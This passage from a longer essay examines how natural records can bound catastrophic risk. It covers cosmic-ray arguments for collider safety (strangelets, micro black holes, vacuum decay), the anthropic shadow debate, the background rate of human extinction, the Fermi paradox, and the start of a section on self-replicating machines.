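If nobody has thought of a mechanism, nobody can check a calculation of its risk or estimate how reliable an argument about it is. The physicist Percy Bridgman made a similar complaint in March 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test. He admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, but he doubted that even the best minds had enough imagination to foresee what might happen in such unfamiliar conditions.

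Even Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's ignition report left out a reaction that was already occurring in the air. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn atmospheric nitrogen into radiocarbon, as cosmic rays do naturally. This reaction posed no risk of ignition, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of radiocarbon in the atmosphere.

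## Cosmic rays and the safety of particle colliders

When calculation can't settle whether an experiment is safe, natural events may already have tested it. Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei, mostly protons, that arrive from space at almost the speed of light. They have been hitting the Earth since it formed, and the most energetic ones produce higher-energy collisions in the air than any accelerator does. If such collisions could destroy a planet, one should have destroyed the Earth long ago. Physicists have worked out this argument in more detail than any other that uses a natural experiment to put a bound on risk.

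They needed it in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. That July, *Scientific American* printed a letter headed "Black Holes at Brookhaven?". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek, commenting on such fears, mentioned "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that colliders might make strangelets, lumps of a new kind of matter. Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about the collider's safety spread through the press. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a review.

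### Vacuum decay, strangelets and black holes

Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might trigger vacuum decay, in which a tiny bubble of a lower-energy state forms, expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

A strangelet would contain many strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. If this kind of matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet. A positively charged one would surround itself with electrons, as an ordinary nucleus does, and stop growing.

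In Einstein's theory, gravity between two particles is far too weak for a collider to make a black hole. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is much stronger at very short distances, so a collider might produce microscopic black holes. These should evaporate almost instantly by Hawking radiation, a quantum process that nearly all physicists accept but nobody has observed directly. Such a black hole could threaten the Earth only if it failed to evaporate, stayed inside the planet and absorbed matter.

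All three dangers depend on amplification, because each collision releases little energy. Two protons colliding in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, release about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes.

### Counting natural collisions

In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so almost all their energy is available to make new particles. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, most of the energy carries the debris forward. If a proton with energy E hits a stationary proton of mass m, the available energy is about √(2Emc²). To match the LHC's design energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), a cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, about 14,000 times the energy of each proton in the LHC.

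Such cosmic rays are rare, but the Earth is large and old. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official safety report, estimated that more than 3 × 10²² of them had struck the Earth. The report expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, had undergone about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹.

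Under the 3/n rule for a record without disasters, the Earth's survival of cosmic rays implies that the whole LHC programme has at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The Sun's survival lowers this limit to 3 in a billion, and the stars' survival lowers it to 3 in 10³¹. The stars' survival is also useful evidence because astronomers could have seen a star destroyed, whereas nobody would have been left to report the Earth's destruction.

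Piet Hut and Martin Rees made the first such calculation in 1983, to test whether colliders could trigger vacuum decay. They counted cosmic-ray collisions throughout our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light could have reached us. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues updated the figures in the Brookhaven review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000). They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred at RHIC's energy or above. RHIC would make some 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so they put the limit on the risk at 2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a collision matching RHIC's needs two of them, which weakens the limit to about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Hut and Rees concluded that proton collisions were safe even at 100 million TeV.

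But a bubble expanding at the speed of light would leave no survivors to observe it, so these limits suffer from an observer selection effect. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later devised a way to correct for it.

### Fast and slow products

A more basic difference between cosmic rays and colliders is the speed of the particles they produce. Whatever a cosmic ray makes when it hits a stationary nucleus keeps moving forward at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, the two beams' motions largely cancel, so a new particle may be almost at rest.

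The difference in speed between cosmic-ray and collider products matters a great deal for black holes, though not for vacuum decay, since a bubble would spread just as fast either way. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculated that an electrically neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth. Stopping it would take some three million kilometres of rock, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. Most black holes from the LHC would escape as well, but a few might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence that slow, neutral products are safe.

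The concern with strangelets is that fast ones might break up when they hit other nuclei, before they could slow down and start to grow, whereas those from a collider might survive.

### Strangelets and the Moon

To assess the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and three other physicists considered cosmic rays hitting the Moon. On Earth, cosmic rays mostly hit light nuclei in the air, but the Moon has no atmosphere and its surface is rich in iron, so heavy nuclei from space hit heavy nuclei on the ground. They estimated how many such collisions had occurred in five billion years, then divided the result by a million as a pessimistic allowance for fast strangelets breaking up.

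The limit depends on which natural collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's. The table gives their results for four choices. "Gold" includes every nucleus of similar or greater charge, and "lower energy" means the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

| Collisions treated as equivalent | Number on the Moon | After allowing for break-up | Limit on disaster over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
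| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | No useful limit |

In the last row, the Moon has had only about as many effective trials as RHIC would perform. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they thought iron was heavy enough and expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies.

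In a 1999 paper, three other physicists, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, had assumed the worst case, in which collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. Strangelets made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would then move fast enough that all of them would break up, while all those made at RHIC would survive, so the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC was safe. The three looked instead at cosmic rays that collide head-on in interstellar space, where the products can be slow. Those strangelets would collect in gas clouds that form stars, and would then destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Because astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, the physicists derived an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the risk over RHIC's lifetime.

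That limit fails if strangelets decay too soon. A strangelet that lasted a thousandth of a second, for example, could stop in the collider's wall and start to grow, but in space it would decay millions of years before a star could form. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

They relied mainly on theory. A strangelet would be cold and loosely bound, and the collisions are so hot that making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. Using a model fitted to the production of ordinary nuclei, they estimated that it would take about 10⁴⁶ collisions to make a dangerous strangelet of one plausible kind, while RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions.

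### Kent's objections

Adrian Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate. He argued that no limit follows from the data alone, and that a tiny limit requires near-certainty about every assumption behind it. Claiming a risk below 2 in a million would require near-certainty that iron was an adequate substitute for gold and that the assumed speeds and break-up rates were right. (Ord and colleagues later expressed the general problem as a formula.) The Brookhaven reviewers had called the distribution of speeds needed to invalidate the lunar limits "bizarre". Kent replied that no odd distribution was necessary, because the limits would also fail if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei made strangelets.

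He found further gaps. Hydrogen in space might turn strangelets into something harmless, while heavier nuclei on Earth let them grow. Even a positively charged strangelet might be dangerous inside the Sun, where pressure could overcome the electrical repulsion. Spacecraft sometimes carry reused detector parts toward the Sun.

Kent's other objection was about the stakes. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow up to 60,000 expected deaths. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 2 in 100,000 because of a copying error, which he corrected in 2015.) The supernova limit of 2 in 100 million would allow up to 120. He argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

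He compared these figures with British rules for nuclear waste, under which a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people was unacceptable. Applying the same standard to six billion people would require a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations would lower that limit to about 10⁻²².

The first version of the Brookhaven review said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspected a mistake in the reasoning. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have been exposed to about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so its survival seems to rule out near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have been exposed to only one on average. Its chance of surviving would then be e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so its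 survival can't rule out a risk that small.

The published limits have the same weakness, because each corresponds to an average of one strangelet on the Moon. A 95 per cent limit would need an average of three, which would raise the limit from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 and the expected deaths to 180,000.

Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring remarks and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. They maintained that theory alone excluded a disaster, and that finding gaps in the cosmic-ray argument did not make dangerous strangelets more likely. They added that no limit is possible under arbitrarily bad assumptions about physics.

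They were right that a gap in the evidence isn't evidence of danger, and Kent agreed that the true risk might be zero. The 60,000 deaths are the most that this limit would allow, not a forecast. But Kent's multiplication is ordinary risk analysis, and calling it absurd doesn't answer it. Anyone who argues from the natural record alone that an experiment is safe has to show that the limit is low enough for what is at stake, and the more cautious lunar limits were too high.

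Later evidence strengthened two of the assumptions. After RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, Ellis and colleagues reported that the same model described the particles from copper and gold collisions. The particles' speeds also varied at least as much as the lunar argument had assumed. These were ordinary particles, so the data support the comparison between iron and gold but do not prove that strangelets would behave the same way.

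### White dwarfs and neutron stars

By 2008 CERN was about to start the LHC, and the public worried mainly about black holes. The risk from electrically charged black holes was easier to assess. Giddings and Mangano showed that the Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop those of well over 100 TeV. The Earth and Sun have survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, which is evidence that such black holes are not dangerous.

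Neutral, stable black holes were harder to rule out, though they are very unlikely to exist. Most black holes from the LHC would start with a charge, and the process that should remove it depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. It would be strange for black holes to lose their charge but not emit Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano nevertheless assumed that neutral, stable black holes could exist and asked how quickly one could grow inside the Earth.

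How long a black hole would take to grow inside the Earth depends on the number of dimensions, counting time as one. With eight or more, growth would take around 100 billion years even on the most pessimistic assumptions. With seven, it would take at least six billion years, longer than the Sun is likely to last. With six, it might take only tens of thousands of years, and in some five-dimensional theories it would take a few hundred thousand. The Earth's survival gives no reassurance about these shorter times, because the Earth might never have stopped a neutral black hole made by cosmic rays.

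White dwarfs filled this gap in the argument because they are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes. They are burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. Giddings and Mangano assumed as few black holes as possible and the slowest possible growth, the opposite of their assumptions for the Earth. Under these assumptions, a white dwarf of about the Sun's mass should have lasted no more than a few thousand years in the dangerous five- and six-dimensional cases, though it might have lasted 80 million years with seven dimensions.

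Strong magnetic fields drain energy from incoming cosmic rays, so the two physicists looked for heavy white dwarfs with weak fields. They listed eight, several more than a billion years old. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed those stars long ago.

The limit is strong partly because the theories that allow these black holes also predict many of them. A white dwarf is no bigger a target than the Earth, but even if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, the least favourable case, more than 5,000 black holes would have stopped inside such a star in ten million years. If collisions made something far more rarely, one star would give a much weaker limit, and astronomers would need to count many stars.

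Neutron stars are denser still, but their magnetic fields keep most of the necessary cosmic rays from reaching the surface. However, some neutron stars have an ordinary star orbiting them. Cosmic rays can hit that companion and make neutral black holes, which would fly on into the neutron star unaffected by its field. If even a tenth of the rays were protons, then on the least favourable assumptions about the black holes' mass, a typical billion-year-old pair would have had about ten chances to destroy the neutron star.

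Kent's point about assumptions still applies, since physicists have to calculate how black holes stop and grow. But that growth depends on gravity and matter at distances much larger than the black hole, where physicists have tested the theory well. The lunar argument, by contrast, needed guesses about the speed, charge and lifetime of an object nobody had seen. Giddings and Mangano thought their limits would probably also cover unknown dangerous objects that interact about as strongly.

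### Larger colliders

The margin shrinks quickly as colliders become more powerful. Physicists have proposed a 100 TeV collider, about seven times the LHC's design energy. A cosmic ray would need about 50 times as much energy to match it as to match the LHC. The number of rays above a given energy falls roughly with the square of that energy, so such rays are about 2,600 times rarer. If the new collider made only as many collisions as the LHC, cosmic rays hitting the Earth would already have produced the equivalent of about 40 of its programmes, compared with 100,000 for the LHC.

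Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, reexamined the black-hole case. They wrote that evaporation should make the danger impossible, but they wanted a test that didn't rely on theory. They found that Giddings and Mangano's simplified method would have missed a third to a half of the black holes that the Earth could trap.

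The astronomical evidence is also harder to use at this energy. Some of the black holes that cosmic rays would make might move too fast for even a white dwarf to stop, and a neutron star's magnetic field keeps out more of the relevant rays. In their abstract, Sokolov and Pshirkov claim to exclude only charged black holes.

### What made the bound strong

The cosmic-ray bound is strongest for stable black holes at the LHC because natural collisions were similar enough to the collider's, had happened far more often than the collider's would, and had occurred where people could have seen the results. Researchers who want to use a natural record in other cases can check for the same three conditions.

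A natural process may resemble an artificial one and still differ in the one respect that matters. Cosmic rays had more than enough energy to match the colliders, but physicists took years to address the difference in the speed of the collision products. Anyone making such a comparison has to ask what would happen after the first step, as well as whether that step already occurs in nature.

The number of trials needed depends on the size of the harm. To keep the limit on expected deaths below one in a world of eight billion people, 3/n must be less than one in eight billion, so nature must have repeated the whole human programme more than 24 billion times. The LHC programme has been repeated 100,000 times on the Earth and a billion times on the Sun, both far too few. The 10³¹ repetitions across all the stars are more than enough, if the stars would have stopped whatever the collisions made.

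The failures must also be visible to someone who survives them. Astronomers would notice if old white dwarfs were missing, but no one would survive vacuum decay to observe it, so it fails this condition despite its 10⁴⁷ trials.

Like a calculated limit, the bound covers deliberate attempts as well as accidents, but only if they involve particle collisions. A bomb or an engineered organism works because somebody has arranged many parts in a particular way, and cosmic-ray collisions have not produced such arrangements.

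## What our survival and the absence of visible aliens can show

The observer selection effect that weakens the limits on vacuum decay also applies, less strongly, to any catastrophe that kills most of the people who might later study it.

Suppose that 1,000 planets have life, and that each faces the same risk, in every million-year period, of a disaster that kills everything on it. If the risk is 1 per cent per period, about 904 planets still have life after ten periods. If it is 50 per cent, only about one does. Observers on the surviving planets would find the same record in both cases, ten million years without a lethal disaster. If observers on the one planet that survived the 50 per cent risk used that record to calculate a 95 per cent upper limit, they would put the risk at no more than 26 per cent per period, about half the true figure.

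### The anthropic shadow

Most disasters would leave some chance of survival. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, worked out how such disasters affect the record. He considered an enormous volcanic eruption that has a chance P of happening in some period, and a chance Q of sparing the species that will later produce observers. With P at 50 per cent and Q at 10 per cent, 500 planets out of 1,000 have an eruption, and observers later appear on 50 of them. They also appear on the 500 planets that had no eruption. Of the 550 planets with observers, then, only one in 11 has an eruption in its past. In general the share is

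PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

which is lower than P whenever eruptions are sometimes fatal. In the example, the true chance is 5.5 times what the survivors' records suggest. For very rare eruptions the ratio approaches 1/Q, which is 10 here. For disasters that nobody could survive, it has no upper limit.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*, where "anthropic" means "to do with the existence of observers". They thought the shadow mattered most for hazards whose frequency geologists estimate from traces on the Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. For example, nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit within the last million years, however common such asteroids might be.

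Evidence from beyond the Earth can reduce the bias. Astronomers can count the stars near the Sun and estimate how often one would pass dangerously close, and that estimate doesn't depend on the Earth having escaped such a pass. Craters also last much longer on the Moon than on the Earth. But in 2010 researchers couldn't date enough lunar craters to be useful, and most of the large ones came from an unusual period about four billion years ago.

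Ćirković and colleagues also criticized Hut and Rees, and CERN's later safety report, for treating the age of the Earth or the solar system as reassuring without accounting for the anthropic shadow. The criticism doesn't affect the evidence from white dwarfs and other distant stars.

### Whether the shadow exists

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but denies that the record misleads anyone. Although every surviving planet has a clean record in the example of the lethal disaster, any particular planet has a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten periods if the risk is 1 per cent per period, and only a 0.1 per cent chance if it is 50 per cent. The survival of life on Earth therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of about 900.

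The same reasoning applies to disasters that sometimes spare life. Suppose geologists find ten eruptions in 110 periods, a rate of one in 11, and know that each had a 10 per cent chance of sparing life. On Ćirković's formula, survivors would expect to find this record if the true rate were one in two. But life would then last 110 periods only about three times in 10²⁹, compared with once in 12,000 if the true rate were one in 11. Once the geologists know there were ten eruptions, the chance that all ten spared life is 0.1¹⁰ whatever the true rate. Their survival therefore gives them no further reason to prefer a higher rate, and one in 11 remains the best estimate.

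Thomas describes this as two effects that cancel out. Given that life survived, the observed frequency suggests a higher true rate. But survival also suggests a lower one, and he thinks Ćirković and colleagues left out this second effect.

Thomas argues that our survival is evidence that sterilising disasters are rare, even though we could not have observed anything else. One objection compares us to a net with six-inch holes, which catches only big fish, so that its catch is no evidence about small ones. Thomas replies that the holes in a net normally have nothing to do with which fish are in the pond, whereas whether a planet has observers depends on how often disasters sterilise it. He imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's geology and would still have been there if the Earth had died. No selection effect distorts her view, so she can infer from the Earth's long survival that fatal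 eruptions are rare. An Earthling with the same data differs only in knowing that he is the Earthling, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate. The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point about a planet where the colour of the sky is linked to past catastrophes. Anyone who already knows the planet's history learns nothing more about the risk from the sky's colour.

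The argument depends on a contested view about how to reason when a hypothesis affects the number of observers. In a large enough universe, some observers will survive by luck however high the risk is, so a person who knew only that observers exist somewhere could not tell a safe universe from a dangerous one. Thomas recommends matching one's expectations to the known chances, as with a coin toss, regardless of how many observers result, and he acknowledges that others disagree. His view is persuasive if people can count the survival of the Earth in particular as evidence, which defenders of the anthropic shadow dispute.

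*A Pin and a Balloon* raises the related worry that past luck may conceal a fragile world. Feedbacks that have kept the climate stable might fail under a new kind of shock, such as a very rapid rise in carbon dioxide. Thomas's argument doesn't remove this worry, because the Earth's survival is evidence about the shocks it has had, and his reasoning doesn't extend that evidence to new kinds.

### Using the date of the Earth's formation

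Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for a limit on how often such catastrophes happen that even someone who believes in the anthropic shadow could accept. They thought human survival alone could not rule out that vacuum decay typically sterilises a given region of space every 10,000 years and that ours has been extremely lucky.

The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other habitable planets. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to produce observers on such a late planet, so almost all observers would live on older ones. Suppose a region's chance of lasting for a time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average wait for a catastrophe. If τ is one billion years, a region is about 20 times as likely to survive until a given date as until three billion years after it. The share of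 observers whose planets formed at time t should then be proportional to the rate at which habitable planets form at that time, multiplied by e^(−t/τ). The time observers usually take to evolve is unknown, but it drops out of the calculation.

Using an existing model of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom found that an observer would have less than a 5 per cent chance of living on a planet as young as the Earth if the average time between catastrophes were below 2.5 billion years. At 99.9 per cent confidence, they found that this average was at least 1.1 billion years, which they rounded to a limit of one catastrophe per billion years. They combined this limit with the Brookhaven review's figure that nature would trigger such a disaster at least 1,000 times more often than accelerators would, and concluded that the annual risk from accelerators was at most one in a trillion.

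Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that the inference fails for most of the catastrophes in question. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, and a black hole or strangelet that passed through beforehand would probably not stay in the area. If observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, a planet has to avoid destruction by asteroids for that long, whenever it formed. Its chance of doing so is e^(−4.6/τ), where τ is the mean time between destructive impacts in billions of years. This chance is the same for every formation date, so the date provides no information about τ.

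Kent is right about planetary catastrophes, but a vacuum decay bubble that arrived before the Earth formed would have prevented it from forming, so the factor e^(−t/τ) belongs in the calculation for vacuum decay. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent, among others, for finding loopholes in the first version, and they use the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. For black holes and strangelets, they rely on the survival of objects whose loss would have left people alive to notice. The planets from Mercury to Neptune are all still there, astronomers have watched intact planets pass in front of other stars, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. None of this would reveal a hazard that killed everything on a planet but left the planet intact.

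Kent also objected to the figure of one in a trillion. On sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review showed only that the accelerator risk was less than a tenth of the natural one, which would make the limit one in ten billion per year. With eight billion people alive, that limit allows up to 0.8 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.008 for one in a trillion. Even one in a trillion is about 1,000 times the risk that Kent had earlier derived from British rules on nuclear waste.

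Correcting for the selection effect makes much less difference than these assumptions about collisions. Thomas calculates that ignoring the effect would give a 95 per cent limit on vacuum decay of one per 4.5 billion years, while Tegmark and Bostrom, who correct for it, get one per 2.5 billion years. The correction therefore loosens the limit by a factor of 1.8. A similar factor would raise the Brookhaven review's limit on vacuum decay from 2 × 10⁻³⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻³⁶.

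Tegmark and Bostrom stated that their limits do not apply to nuclear war, engineered microbes or nanotechnology. The limits do apply to particle accelerators, but only because nature already produces similar collisions.

### How long humans have lasted

The length of time humans have survived also puts an upper limit on the likely risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unidentified ones. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. A species would have a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long if the rate were 1 in 87,000 per year, and a one-in-a-million chance if it were 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the true rate was probably below 1 in 87,000 and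 almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested these limits for selection bias. Only a species that has developed science can do the calculation, so perhaps any species able to do it must have a long history. They tried four models of how long a species takes to develop this ability. In the simplest, the ability arrives by chance in a single step. Even if that step would normally take billions of years, the limits loosen by less than a factor of two. This is because, if the extinction rate were very high, the few species that developed the ability in time would have done so unusually quickly, and would find that they had a short history. For example, if extinction typically came after 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, the successful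 species would have needed only about 1,000 years on average.

The exception is a model in which the capability always takes the same fixed time. If that time is nearly 200,000 years, every observer finds a survival record at least that long, and by this reasoning the record gives no useful limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found a fixed schedule implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests that the timing can vary a good deal. Models with many steps, or with a step that becomes much more likely over time, can come close to a fixed schedule, but only by making an early start extremely improbable.

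Thomas would apply no correction even under the fixed schedule. If science takes 200,000 years to develop, any species that has it must have survived that long. That survival is evidence of a low extinction rate, however the species learned of it.

The table shows how much weaker the limits become for someone who accepts the correction. The figures for human survival come from the single-step model at its most pessimistic.

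| Evidence | Limit at face value | Limit after correction | Loosened by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vacuum decay so far (95 per cent confidence) | One per 4.5 billion years | One per 2.5 billion years | 1.8 |
| 200,000 years of human survival (probable limit) | 1 in 87,000 per year | About 1 in 50,000 per year | 1.7 |
| 200,000 years of human survival (almost certain limit) | 1 in 14,000 per year | 1 in 12,000 per year | 1.2 |
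| The same, if science takes a fixed 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 per year | None | No limit remains |
| Survival of distant stars | As calculated for colliders | Unchanged | 1 |

We can check this against other species, since their extinction would not have stopped people from studying them. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for each species. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. Supervolcanic eruptions may be more frequent, as one recent estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, close to the almost certain limit. But the largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, did not wipe people out, and communities in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

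A more serious difficulty is that the limits concern extinction, while Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the population. Some researchers have suggested that the Toba eruption cut the human population to about 1,000. Others dispute this, but even if it were true, Toba would still count as a survival in the 200,000-year record. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and the fossil record contains no case of a population that depends on global trade and electricity facing an eruption on that scale, so nobody knows how one would cope. Modern societies also have food stocks, medicine and people on every continent, so they could be less likely than hunter-gatherers to go extinct but more likely to collapse.

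Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their limits cover only risks that have stayed the same or declined, but they show that the limits can still be useful when modern conditions make a natural hazard worse. For example, anyone who thinks that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction has to explain how modern conditions increased the risk at least 14-fold, or 870-fold on the strictest limit. Easy catastrophic technologies have no natural baseline to multiply. People who lived before a weapon existed were not in danger from it, so their survival sets no limit on its risk.

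### The silence of the sky

Other civilisations would be better evidence, since some might have gone further with technology than people have. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The economist Robin Hanson (1998) took up the question in *The Great Filter*, arguing that because space nearby looks dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically small chance of giving rise to life that expands and lasts. He called whatever makes the chance so small the Great Filter, and asked how far along it humanity is. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) recounts that he identified nine steps between dead matter and visible colonisation of space. People have been lucky if the improbable steps are behind us, but if the hardest is still ahead, something stops nearly every civilisation that reaches roughly the human stage.

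An easy catastrophic technology would fit the second possibility unusually well. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so many civilisations might discover the same method. If it were cheap enough, even well-governed societies might fail to stop one individual from using it. Nuclear war is a less convincing candidate because it depends more on local politics. In *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, Alfano (2026) estimates that the yearly risk of nuclear war is roughly 0.1 to 2 per cent when weapons are on high alert. If nuclear war always ended a civilisation, 37 per cent of civilisations would survive for 1,000 years at the lower rate, but only about two in a billion would at the higher. Alfano acknowledges that his risk estimates mostly reflect assumptions about how often a crisis escalates, since only eight historical incidents met his criteria.

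Anders Sandberg's essay *Cool risks outside the envelope of nature* was prompted by an experiment that cooled a large copper vessel below any natural temperature. Either aliens are around, the filter is behind us, or it is ahead of us. He thinks nobody can reasonably give any of these a probability below about 1 per cent, because people make mistakes at about that rate on almost everything. A 1 per cent chance of a future filter is alarming, since such a filter would reliably destroy civilisations even when they know it may exist. Civilisations tend to create conditions that nature has not, and a future filter could exist because some of those conditions are deadly.

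That 1 per cent is a minimum chosen out of humility and is not based on the silence. How much the silence adds depends on how many civilisations people should have expected to see. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that the answer may well be none. Scientists are so uncertain about some of the steps that lead to a civilisation, such as the origin of life, that an average can mislead them. Suppose, for illustration, that a galaxy is equally likely to produce 1,000 civilisations or to have a one-in-a-million chance of producing any. The average is 500, yet the galaxy is empty about half the time. They also point out that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the silence. If a million civilisations arose and 99 per cent destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain. They conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no good reason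 for pessimism about human survival.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake between the two positions. Let a be the probability, before anyone looks at the sky, that no other civilisation has arisen within view. Let f be the probability that technology destroys every civilisation before it becomes visible. Assume that if others have arisen, there have been so many that people would see some unless technology destroyed them all. Once people have found the sky silent, the probability that technology is this dangerous becomes

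f / (a + (1 − a)f).

If f starts at 1 per cent, the silence raises it to 1.1 per cent when a is 90 per cent, to 2 per cent when a is 50 per cent and to 9 per cent when a is 10 per cent. The silence is therefore weak evidence of danger for anyone who already thought it quite likely that we were alone, and fairly strong evidence for anyone who was confident that the galaxy should be full of civilisations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord make a good case for thinking it quite likely that we are alone, but even then the silence doesn't bring f below 1 per cent.

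If Thomas is right about volcanoes, and the Earth's survival is evidence that planets are fairly safe, then the appearance of intelligent life on the Earth should be evidence that intelligence arises fairly easily. That would lower a and make the absence of visible aliens more worrying. How much it would lower a depends on the same unsettled questions about observers.

The calculation also assumes that surviving civilisations would be visible, but one that stayed safely on its own planet for a million years could look the same from a distance as one that had destroyed itself. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that few civilisations build the self-extending industry needed to spread beyond their own planet. It also describes an older proposal in which colonisation gradually stops and leaves large regions empty.

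The absence of visible aliens also would not reveal a catastrophe from which civilisations recover. Even if every inhabited planet at some point discovered a cheap weapon that killed 15 per cent of its population, many civilisations could still be visible.

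## Evolution and the absence of runaway replicators

Organisms have been copying themselves and competing with one another on Earth for almost four billion years, and none has turned the rest of the living world into copies of itself. If an organism that could do this were easy to make, one should have evolved by now, so it is probably hard to make.

The argument has the same form as the one from cosmic rays, but with far more trials. The Earth holds about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria. If each divided only once a year, they would go through 10⁴⁰ divisions in two billion years. Under the 3/n rule, the chance that any one division starts a runaway would be at most 3 in 10⁴⁰. Anyone who accepts the anthropic shadow should trust that figure less, because a replicator that consumed everything would have left nobody to notice. A bigger problem is that most divisions only repeated an earlier test, since a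 bacterium usually copies its DNA without a mistake.

### Grey goo and 99 doublings

In a 1972 lecture quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines within a century or so. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described how microscopic versions, built atom by atom, might go wrong. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells might crowd out real plants, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the "grey goo" problem, though Drexler pointed out that the machines need not be grey or gooey.

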